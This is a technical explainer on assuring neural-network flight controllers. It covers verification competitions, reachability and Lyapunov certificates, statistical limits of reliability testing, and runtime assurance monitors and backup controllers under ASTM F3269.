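Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Each tool must prove a property of a network, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. ACAS Xu is now one of the easier tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the seven tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. These results can't be compared exactly with the ten days of 2017, because the competition uses faster hardware and checks some properties on more networks, but most of the improvement probably comes from better algorithms.

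α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and again in 2026, when the results table in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, had grown to 13 tools. The organisers also introduced a new format for writing properties, which can describe several networks, or several uses of the same one, in a single problem. This should make two-copy properties like the altimeter example easier to state, though not necessarily easier to prove.

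Verification is harder for larger networks and for properties that cover a wider range of inputs. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems on image-recognition networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, where each problem concerned only tiny changes to one image. Six tools solved all 62 problems on networks from Collins Aerospace, which have up to 262,000 parameters and estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Many of those properties also covered a limited range around a recorded case. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the practical limit of exact verification at a few thousand neurons. That looks too pessimistic for these local properties, but it is a fair warning about properties that have to hold over a large region.

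The altitude controller is relatively easy to verify. It has three inputs and 128 ReLUs, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, and with so few inputs a tool can divide the whole input range into small boxes if necessary. Current tools could probably prove or disprove many properties of its pitch command across the entire operational design domain. A controller that works from camera images, with thousands of inputs, would be much harder to verify.

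Some of the easiest properties to prove are also the least valuable. For example, two lines of conventional code can keep the pitch command within 10 degrees, so there is no need to prove that the network stays within that limit. Proof is more useful for properties that a simple limit can't enforce, such as raising the nose when the aircraft is low.

### Following the loop through time

A proof about individual commands doesn't show that the aircraft will hold its altitude. If the hand-written law had no climb-rate term, it would still raise the nose whenever the aircraft is low and lower it whenever the aircraft is high. A verifier would confirm both properties, but the aircraft could keep overshooting its target.

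Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain head-on encounters. They left open whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision. To answer that, engineers have to analyse the network together with the aircraft.

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states at once. The tool begins with a box of possible heights, speeds and other quantities. It bounds every command the network could give anywhere in the box, uses the equations of motion to work out where the aircraft could be at the next control step, and repeats. If the resulting sets contain no unsafe state, no flight that starts in the box can reach one within the time analysed.

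The main difficulty is that small overestimates compound from step to step. Suppose the next altitude error is e + u, where e is the current error and u is the command, and the controller always gives u = −0.5e. The error halves at every step, so if it starts between −100 and 100 feet, it will be within about 0.1 feet of zero after ten steps. But a tool that treats e and u as independent ranges adds ±100 to ±50 and gets ±150 feet after one step and ±5,767 feet after ten.

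To avoid this, modern tools keep formulas that relate the command to the state. CROWN-Reach combines α,β-CROWN's linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the plant's motion that include a guaranteed error margin. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs, because one run that violates the property rules out a proof.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a "friendly competition" in which four such tools worked on 12 problems. The problems give an idea of the scale that researchers consider realistic:

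| System | State variables | Network | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | Does the car keep a safe distance for 5 seconds? |
| Cart with a swinging weight | 4 | 3 hidden layers | Does it stay within bounds for 20 seconds? |
| Simplified car steering to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 units | Does it arrive within 10 seconds? |

The starting sets are also small. In the steering problem, the car's starting position varies by only 0.05 units along each axis, and the car has to travel about ten units. A cruise segment lasts hours and can begin in many conditions, so an engineer would need a great many of these analyses, and none of them would cover the whole segment.

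### Certificates that cover all future time

A Lyapunov certificate replaces the long calculation with a condition on a single step. It is a function V of the system's state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces V, the system has to keep moving towards the target, much as a ball with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl. In the halving example, V = e² works because one step changes it to (0.5e)² = 0.25e², which is smaller for every error except zero, so the same line of algebra covers all future steps.

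For a learned controller, developers usually make V a neural network too, and train it together with the controller. They then join the controller, a model of the system it controls and V into one network, and use an ordinary verifier to prove that V decreases everywhere in the region where V is below a chosen value c. Since V can only fall there, a system that starts inside the region can't leave.

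VNN-COMP 2025 included this problem for a drone that moves in two dimensions and has six state variables. The task was to prove that V decreases in rings where V lies between two values. Very close to the target, the decrease becomes too small to prove easily, so engineers may have to handle that area separately. The α,β-CROWN team reported that a new method cut the size of such problems and their total running time by more than half.

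Kaulen and colleagues also give results for a related type of certificate, similar to the barrier functions that some safety monitors use. It defines a set of states that satisfy the safety limits and that the controller keeps the system within. The control tasks had two to six state variables, and the combined networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 certificates and found counterexamples to the other six.

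Six variables are just about enough to describe an aircraft's height, speed and pitching motion, ignoring turns. A model of an aircraft moving freely in three dimensions normally needs at least 12, plus more for the engines and the actuators that move the control surfaces. The altitude controller is therefore near the limit of what researchers have demonstrated for whole control loops, although its network alone is small.

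### Properties that somebody has to write

A verifier checks only the properties that engineers give it, and these can be wrong. The 35 networks that failed the second ACAS Xu property were built to favour repeating the previous advice, so "clear of conflict" could score worst, even with a distant intruder, if the previous advice had been to turn. The developers concluded that this behaviour was acceptable, which means the property was too strict.

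Missing properties are more dangerous because nothing draws attention to them. The ten ACAS Xu properties cover only some regions and some types of mistake. Christensen and colleagues point out that proving such properties does not show that a network agrees with the lookup table everywhere. Their design, called a safety net, uses the table as the specification and stores corrections wherever the network differs from it.

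Most learned controllers have no such table. Engineers would have to write properties for the altitude controller from its requirements, and a requirement such as "hold altitude smoothly in turbulence" is hard to turn into sets X and Y. The FAA and NASA have studied three overarching properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. A proof is strong evidence of correctness but no evidence of intent, and it helps show innocuity only for harms that someone has already thought of.

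### Models that may be wrong

A proof about the whole loop applies to the equations that model the plant, and the real plant may behave differently. In the halving example, suppose the aircraft responds to each command five times as strongly as the model assumes. The next error is then e − 2.5e = −1.5e. An aircraft that is 100 feet low ends up 150 feet high, then 225 feet low, even though the proof that the error shrinks is correct for the model.

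Engineers can include some uncertainty in the proof. If the response could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the modelled strength, each step multiplies the error by a factor between 0.25 and 0.75, so V = e² still decreases. But wider uncertainty makes a proof harder to find, and engineers have to justify the range they choose. For the altitude controller, they need flight data with different weights and amounts of ice. The proof lets them conclude more from those flight tests, but they still need the tests.

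Some benchmarks also simplify the controlled system to make a proof possible. In the drone problem, a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion replaces the actual equations. In a collision-avoidance problem described by Sasaki and colleagues, the intruder keeps to a constant horizontal path, so a proof would not cover an intruder that turns.

Cameras create a similar problem. Another VNN-COMP benchmark uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from images. Researchers replaced the camera with a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. This cut the inputs to four, and six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems in 2025. The results hold for every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but those images may not include any that look like a real runway in low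 sun.

### Exact and rounded numbers

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In common single-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because rounding drops the 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two processors that add up a unit's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network.

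This happened in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers scored the results twice, once strictly and once allowing an error of one millionth. With the allowance, they accepted more counterexamples, so more claimed proofs counted as wrong. The tool NNV went from no wrong answers to 19. On the 200 image problems, NNV had reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. Rounding may not be the only reason, since one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

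The organisers changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample's inputs must now meet the stated limits exactly, and a fixed version of the software calculates the output. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of one ten-thousandth, the tool gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and accept that a counterexample's validity depends on the software used to check it.

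Rounding affects the verifier as well. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and regularly checked the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. Some newer tools, such as the French PyRAT, are designed to account for rounding errors. Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs, so a regulator would need a reason to trust the tool. A promising approach is to have the verifier output its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. The VNN-COMP organisers want to require this eventually.

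Engineers should verify the network with the weights that the avionics computer will store, because converting the weights can change the output far more than rounding does. They can also allow for rounding error by proving a slightly stronger property than they need. In the small example, y never exceeds 0.5, so an error of one millionth can't push it past 0.6, but it could push it past 0.5. In ACAS Xu, rounding can change the advice if two scores are almost equal. Engineers could prove that, with an intruder directly ahead, the score for "clear of conflict" is always above the lowest score by more than the largest possible rounding error, rather than proving only that it is never the lowest.

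## How much testing can show about failure rates

Tests of the finished equipment can expose failures that nobody thought of, which a proof cannot do. But dangerous failures should be rare, and even a test record with no failures is only limited evidence of how rare they are.

### The zero-failure bound

Assume that a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). If engineers see no failures in t hours, they can reject any rate that would have given such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies

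e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t

After 3,000 failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one failure per 1,000 hours. Lowering that bound to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, adding nearly 600 years for the fleet.

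Some equipment acts only on demand, so engineers count trials instead of hours. If each trial succeeds with probability R, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, 59 successes in a row show at least 95% reliability at 95% confidence, whether the trials involve machines or human operators. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 299 successes. A reactor protection system that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands needs about 30,000, which a simulator running one demand a minute could finish in about three weeks. Testing is therefore a practical way to show moderate levels of reliability.

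If a test is set at 95% confidence, a controller with an unacceptable failure rate would pass at most 5% of the time. People easily misread this as a 95% probability that a controller that passes is good enough. Suppose 1,000 designs take the test, of which 10 almost never fail and 990 are slightly worse than the limit. All 10 good designs would probably pass, but so would about 50 bad ones, so only about one in six of the designs that passed would be good enough.

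### Attempts to get round the bound

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined several ways to shorten the test. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. If a system just met that target, 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

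Testers could also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

Redundancy does not reduce the testing needed, because showing that redundant programs rarely fail together takes as much testing as showing that the whole system rarely fails. Suppose a system has three separately written programs with a voter, and each program fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. But in an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century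 of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would understate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Faster computers have weakened one of their arguments. They doubted that engineers could test real-time software much faster than it runs in service. The University of Virginia's dosing network makes a decision every five minutes and needs 1.4 milliseconds for each, so a computer can run an hour's worth of decisions in 17 milliseconds. Running 30 million hours' worth would take about six days, if simulating the patients took no time. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that engineers would then have to doubt the test equipment, which here includes the simulated patients, and whatever decides which outputs are correct.

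Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli's by another route. They asked what an observer with no earlier opinion should believe after a system has run for t hours without failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is only 50%. For an observer to give the system even odds of running a million hours without failure after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours, the observer must have believed in roughly those odds before the test.

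They also checked whether a good development process could justify that belief. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the expected chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that chance is about 92%, provided the new system resembles the old ones. Nobody has ten learned flight controllers with long service records.

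One response to these results is to rely on development assurance instead of a measured failure rate, as aviation does for software. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought this provided far less assurance than required. They suggested instead designing systems so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. They cited British nuclear guidance that allowed no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By 2011, they were stressing that they had never proposed a fixed limit for all software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably impractical in many others.

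Development assurance is weaker for a neural network than for ordinary code, which makes test evidence more important without making it any more powerful.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with earlier evidence. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor must state before the test how likely each possible failure rate is. Few people can justify all these probabilities, and when a test produces no failures, their exact values can determine the answer. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate meets the designers' goal. The method then finds the most pessimistic full set of probabilities that fits this belief.

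Let θ be the confidence that the rate is no higher than the goal ε, and let p be the limit that the assessor wants to claim. The worst case puts the remaining doubt just above p, where a test has most trouble detecting it. For 95% confidence after a clean test, the required amount of testing is approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars. The limit was the fatality rate of human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal was a rate a hundred times lower. The table gives the paper's results for cars. The last row and the aircraft column were calculated from the formula for a limit of one failure per billion hours.

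| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Failure-free miles, car | Failure-free hours, aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (3/t) | 275 million | 3 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 755 million |
| 95% | None | None |

Strong earlier evidence cuts the testing to a quarter, which could matter a great deal for a car, but the aircraft would still need 86,000 years of flight. In the last row, an assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no test, because they have already assumed the conclusion. If the assessor starts from this kind of belief, no amount of testing can support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the goal.

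A failure during testing also increases the number of miles needed. After one fatality, an assessor who began 90% confident that the car almost never fails needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about 4 fatalities per billion miles. An assessor who began with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, needs 1.15 billion. The first assessor needs more because a car that almost never fails would probably not have had the accident, so the accident is strong evidence against the original belief.

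The argument therefore depends on the source of θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of it could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by established methods because they contain no machine learning. That seems reasonable, but it gives confidence in the subsystems rather than in the network. A proof about the network could also contribute to θ, though its contribution would have to be reduced to allow for properties that nobody specified.

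A monitor that brakes a car can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard, and some logs record only that it failed, not which way. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even a deliberately conservative use of such logs can produce dangerously optimistic safety claims.

### Looking for failures on purpose

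Most test hours are uneventful, so engineers can save time by simulating difficult conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. The standard technique is importance sampling. Suppose severe gusts occur on one flight in 100,000 and the altitude controller mishandles 2% of them, so that it fails about once in 5 million flights. Engineers who simulate 10,000 flights with severe gusts would see about 200 failures, or 2%. Multiplying that by 1 in 100,000 estimates the overall failure rate with a small fraction of the simulated flights otherwise needed.

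In exchange, they have to know how often severe gusts occur. If the real figure is one flight in 10,000, their estimate is ten times too low, and more simulations will not correct it. The 10,000 runs also provide no evidence about failures in calm air. More elaborate versions, such as the cross-entropy method, use early runs to find the conditions that come closest to failure, then concentrate later runs on them. They too can miss a failure in a region that looked safe. Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches typically depend on validated simulation models, detailed data or a fully specified prior. Validating the simulation model is probably the hardest of these requirements to meet when engineers trained the learned controller in the same simulator.

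### Bounds for data the network has not seen

A separate test set with no failures gives a tight version of the generalisation bound that EASA wants. After 10,000 independent cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, compared with the 1.2% that Hoeffding's inequality gave.

Developers would also like to count the training data, which is usually far larger. The difficulty is that training chose the weights to fit those examples, so a good score on them is partly a product of the choice. A generalisation bound based on training data corrects for this by counting how many networks training could have chosen. If there are M possibilities, and the chosen one makes no errors on n independent examples, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is below

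(ln M + ln 20) / n

The altitude network has 4,481 numbers. If each takes 8 bits, M is 2 to the power of 35,848, and ln M is about 24,850. With 3.6 million independent training examples, the bound is 0.7%. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about 25 trillion training examples, compared with 3 billion examples in a separate test set. PAC-Bayes methods give smaller bounds when training ends close to a starting point that the developers fixed beforehand, but they also assume that the examples are independent and that new data come from the same source.

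All these figures are error rates per command, not failures per hour. A controller that issues ten commands a second issues 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.7% would allow about 250 bad commands an hour. Whether those bad commands matter depends on the rest of the control loop.

### A proposed statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a pass-or-fail certificate based on this kind of evidence. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate. Two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, would then estimate whether the network stays within that probability, without access to its weights.

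RoMA starts from one input, such as an image of a pedestrian, and makes many copies with small random changes. It records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and applies a standard transformation if they don't. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category, averages the results and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

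RoMA has done fairly well in modest-scale tests. On small ACAS Xu networks, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, it came within one percentage point and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test with misspelled text, it estimated 94.44% and 93.94% when the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%, even though the scores weren't normally distributed.

The main example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure per billion hours, which the developers would divide among glare, lens damage and sensor noise. Levy and Perl describe the procedure but report no measured failure rate for the system. An aviation regulator would have several reasons to reject such a certificate at that level:

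- An error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.
- To make Hoeffding's margin as small as one in a billion at 99% confidence, gRoMA would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, that would take some 73,000 years.
- A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations out on a bell curve, while a few thousand samples mostly test its middle. If one disturbance in 100,000 causes a failure, 1,000 samples have a 99% chance of missing it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow region of failures could lead to a false certificate.
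- The procedure starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians that the network misses without any disturbance.
- The limit is per hour, but the tools give a probability per input, and the example doesn't convert one into the other.

The proposal is more useful for moderate claims. A margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 inputs, and the result could help answer the FAA's questions about sensitivity and statistical confidence. Publicly setting the acceptable failure rate before the test is also a good idea, regardless of the statistical method.

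### Different conditions and retrained networks

Every figure so far holds only if conditions in service resemble those in the test. If a controller runs for 30,000 hours without failure, but only 30 of those hours are in icing conditions, the overall bound is one failure per 10,000 hours, while the bound for icing is 3/30, or one failure per 10 hours. An airline that spends a tenth of its time in ice could therefore have one failure per 100 hours, a hundred times the overall bound, without contradicting the test. For this reason, *CUBICS* (2026) describes Bayesian methods that let the failure rate vary with the environment, though they help only with conditions that someone has recorded.

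Retraining raises a harder version of the same problem because it can change every weight. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Under that rule, each update resets the count of hours to zero. If 1,000 aircraft fly 250 hours each a month and the manufacturer retrains the network monthly, no version accumulates more than 250,000 hours. The best possible bound on the failure rate is then about one failure per 80,000 hours, slightly short of the target for a major failure condition.

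Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful when the new version is probably at least as good. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing the new version would need after the old one had driven 69 million miles without failure. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no more testing, one who is 99% confident needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80% confident needs 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had strong evidence that the old version met its goal but has only a comparison for the new one.

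*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) covers changes of environment. Its example is a car that moves from winter to summer driving, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. There, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

Developers could support the claim that a retrained network is "no worse" than the old one by running both on the same recorded inputs, as an FDA change plan might require. If their commands never differ by more than a tenth of a degree over millions of readings, high confidence may be reasonable. But a developer who retrains to correct a fault wants the commands to differ in some conditions, and the old network's hours of service provide the least support for the new one in those conditions.

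## Independent monitors and backup controllers

Test evidence loses much of its value when developers retrain a network. Runtime assurance avoids part of this problem by basing the safety argument on a monitor and a backup controller. The learned controller operates most of the time, but the monitor, which is simpler, checks it during operation and switches to the backup when safety is at risk. Engineers can develop the monitor and the backup by established methods, and most of the evidence for them remains valid when retraining changes all 4,481 numbers in the altitude network.

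### From proposal to takeover

Suppose the altitude controller is holding 10,000 feet and must never sink more than 500 feet below that, because other aircraft may be flying 1,000 feet lower. The system repeats these steps several times a second:

1. An input check rejects invalid sensor readings.
2. The network proposes a pitch command.
3. The monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within the 500-foot limit.
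4. If it could, the network's command goes to the elevator. If the margin is about to run out, a switch connects the backup instead.
5. The backup levels the aircraft and brings it back towards 10,000 feet, after which the monitor may reconnect the network.

The prediction in the third step is the hard part. Suppose the backup can change the vertical speed by 8 feet per second each second, about a quarter of gravity, and that detection and switching take one second. An aircraft sinking at v feet per second loses v feet during the delay and another v²/16 feet while it levels off. At 50 feet per second it loses 206 feet in total, so the monitor has to act before the aircraft is 294 feet low. At 20 feet per second it loses only 45 feet, so the monitor can act much later. A careful designer would add a margin, since the network may steepen the descent during the delay.

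The monitor needs no information about why the network put the aircraft into a descent. The main argument for the design in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) is that the network may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps that behaviour from affecting safety. This partly answers the FAA's worry about innocuity, because engineers have to show that the monitor catches dangerous behaviour instead of finding every odd behaviour in the network.

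### The Simplex architecture and ASTM F3269

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller runs the system and a simpler, well-understood one protects it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea of monitors and backup controllers to this architecture, which Seto and others proposed for control systems in 1998. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto of using simplicity to control complexity.

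The standards organisation ASTM International turned this into an industry standard in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), describes an untrusted "complex function" surrounded by four types of trusted component: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. It defines two boundaries. The outer one, 500 feet in the example, is the safety limit, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, which in the example changes with the rate of descent. ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft but allows its use on parts of crewed ones.

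Designers also have to work out where the protection applies. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each recovery function is known to work, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the same for each monitor, then

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Suppose the monitor works from 220 to 320 knots, but engineers can show that the backup is safe in ice only above 240 knots. In ice, coverage runs from 240 to 320 knots, and the designer must either build another backup or forbid slower flight in those conditions. As written, the formula is slightly too permissive, because it would count a point that has a monitor and a backup even if the monitor can't trigger the backup. Nagarajan and colleagues correct this in their text, which requires a monitor that can trigger a suitable recovery.

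The architecture is attractive for certification because the complex function, here the network, does not have to reach the assurance level it would otherwise need. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted components must reach that level instead. If a wrong command could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch, input manager and backup must all meet level A, which is demanding but familiar work for short conventional programs. ASTM lists another benefit: developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

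The quality of the network still matters because, as with a reactor's feedwater controller, the protection has to work each time the network makes an error. Suppose the network drives the aircraft towards the limit once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to stop it once in 10,000 attempts. The aircraft then crosses the limit about once in 10 million hours, which just meets the requirement for a hazardous failure condition. This assumes that the monitor and backup are no more likely to fail in conditions where the network makes errors than at other times, but ice could easily affect all three. ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

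Regulators have not settled how much credit to give monitors and backup controllers. In the United States, Brat and Pai wrote separate recommendations for the monitor, the backup and the architecture to inform the FAA. The FAA-sponsored report of June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assessed runtime assurance alongside contingency management, which means planning responses to failures in advance. It still recommended more research into real-time monitoring and how people interact with AI. In Europe, EASA refuses to lower a network's level just because it sits inside a larger system, which limits what the architecture can achieve in certification.

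### Trimming a command instead of replacing it

Switching is abrupt. A filter based on a control barrier function instead changes the learned command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state that is positive where the system is safe and zero at the limit. At each moment the filter picks the command u closest to the network's command, subject to

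dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The condition lets h fall at a rate at most proportional to its current value. If h starts positive, it stays at or above h(0)·e^(−αt), which shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

Take a cart on a track that must not pass 10 metres. Its position is x, the controller commands its velocity u, and α is 0.5 per second. Then h = 10 − x, and since h falls by a metre whenever the cart advances by one, dh/dt = −u. The condition becomes

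u ≤ 0.5·(10 − x)

At 8 metres, the highest permitted speed is 1 metre per second. If the network commands 3, the filter cuts it to 1, and if the network commands 0.6, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the network keeps commanding speeds above the limit, the limit falls as the cart moves forward. After two more seconds, the cart has 0.74 metres left and may move at only 0.37 metres per second.

If the position sensor reads half a metre low, the filter receives 7.5 metres when the cart is at 8, and permits 1.25 metres per second. At the true limit of 10 metres it receives 9.5 and still permits 0.25 metres per second. If the network keeps driving the cart at the permitted speed, the cart goes from 8 metres to 10 in about 3.2 seconds and then creeps towards 10.5, although the filter has satisfied its condition throughout. Setting the filter's limit at 9.5 metres prevents this. But if the sensor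 reads half a metre high, the cart will then stop at 9, so the designer gives up as much as a metre of track to guard against a half-metre error.

The example also assumes that the cart obeys instantly. If its speed can fall by only 2 metres per second each second, it needs 2.25 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. A cart already moving that fast at 8 metres will pass the limit whatever the filter commands. A better h would include the speed, such as h = 10 − x − v²/4. This h is already negative in that situation, so a filter using it would have slowed the cart earlier. The cart can also pass the limit if the computer updates the command only every three seconds, because a permitted speed of 1 metre per second would carry it from 8 metres to 11 between updates.

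Finding a suitable h is easy for a cart but hard for an aircraft, because h must account for speed, pitch, weight and ice, and every state it counts as safe must have at least one permitted command. Tools can sometimes prove that such a command always exists for systems with a handful of state variables. A filter can also hide a bad network. If it cuts nearly every command from 3 to 1, the cart moves smoothly and nobody has a reason to investigate, so it makes sense to record each intervention and its size.

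### What has flown

The best-known runtime assurance system in service is the automatic ground collision avoidance system for aircraft. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and intervenes only when impact is imminent. It then takes control, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the path is clear. ASTM uses it as a worked example and treats the pilot as the unassured function, because a licence is some evidence of competence but a pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

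The US Air Force began fielding the system on F-16 fighters in 2014 and has credited it with saving at least ten pilots. These rescues show that an automatic backup can wait until very late and still work. They are much weaker evidence of its reliability, because a count of rescues leaves out occasions when the system failed to act or acted needlessly. The F-16's monitor can also wait longer than one on a large airliner could, because the fighter can roll upright and pull up at about 5 g, twice the load that designers of large airliners normally have to allow for.

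The most prominent flight tests of learned controllers used the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2024 the American defence research agency DARPA announced that machine-learning agents had flown it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The programme had made 21 flights since December 2022 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agents but, according to DARPA, never needed to during the dogfights. The tests support ASTM's claim about rapid upgrades, since few teams would change flight software that quickly without a trusted backup. They are weak evidence of safety, because even 21 flights without a disconnection would be compatible with a 13% chance of needing one on the next flight.

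### Monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence

A monitor can watch the aircraft, as in these examples, or the network. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper sets five objectives for monitors that watch the network. The right-hand column shows how a developer might apply these objectives to the altitude controller.

| Objective | What the developer should provide | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output, from measurements or quantified uncertainty | Compare the commands of five separately trained networks |
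| EXP-05 | Monitoring that inputs stay within the operational design domain, in range and distribution | Airspeed between 220 and 320 knots, and a normal pattern of altitude errors |
| EXP-06 | Monitoring that outputs stay within the specified performance limits | Pitch command within its limit and changing no faster than specified |
| EXP-07 | Monitoring that confidence stays at the specified level | The five commands differ by less than 1 degree |
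| EXP-08 | Recording of the monitoring results | Store every alert for the operator, the designer and investigators |

EASA's draft Issue 03 renumbers its objectives, as Christensen and colleagues point out, so these labels may not last.

A range check alone does not satisfy EXP-05, because the objective refers to the "distribution" of inputs. Suppose altitude errors in the training data average zero, with a standard deviation of 50 feet. A single reading of 20 feet low is unremarkable. But if 100 readings, spaced far enough apart to be independent, average 20 feet low, that average is four standard errors from the training average. This shows that something has changed, perhaps that ice has formed on the wings, even though every reading was in range and the network has no input for ice.

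Confidence is the least trustworthy of these signals, because five networks trained in the same simulator share its errors and can agree closely on a wrong command. Low confidence is a good reason to switch to the backup, but the other checks should stay just as strict when confidence is high. EASA places these objectives under explainability. They require detection and recording but don't specify what should take over when a check fails, so a developer would have to combine them with something like ASTM's recovery function.

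### Storing the network's known mistakes

In collision avoidance, designers have a table with the right answer for each listed situation, which allows a different kind of protection. In their 2026 study of safety nets, Christensen and colleagues train networks on the table, run them on every entry, and store the entries that a network gets wrong in a small correction table. In operation, the system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

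The tests used two simplified open-source systems. The horizontal one uses 40 networks, each covering 53,792 situations, and the vertical one uses nine, each covering about 4 million. Since the developers want the network to memorise the table, they train and test on the same data, which would be a serious mistake in most machine learning. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best, reproducing at least 97% of the entries. A less accurate network only makes the correction table longer. With the corrections included, the horizontal system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table, and the vertical one was more than ten times smaller.

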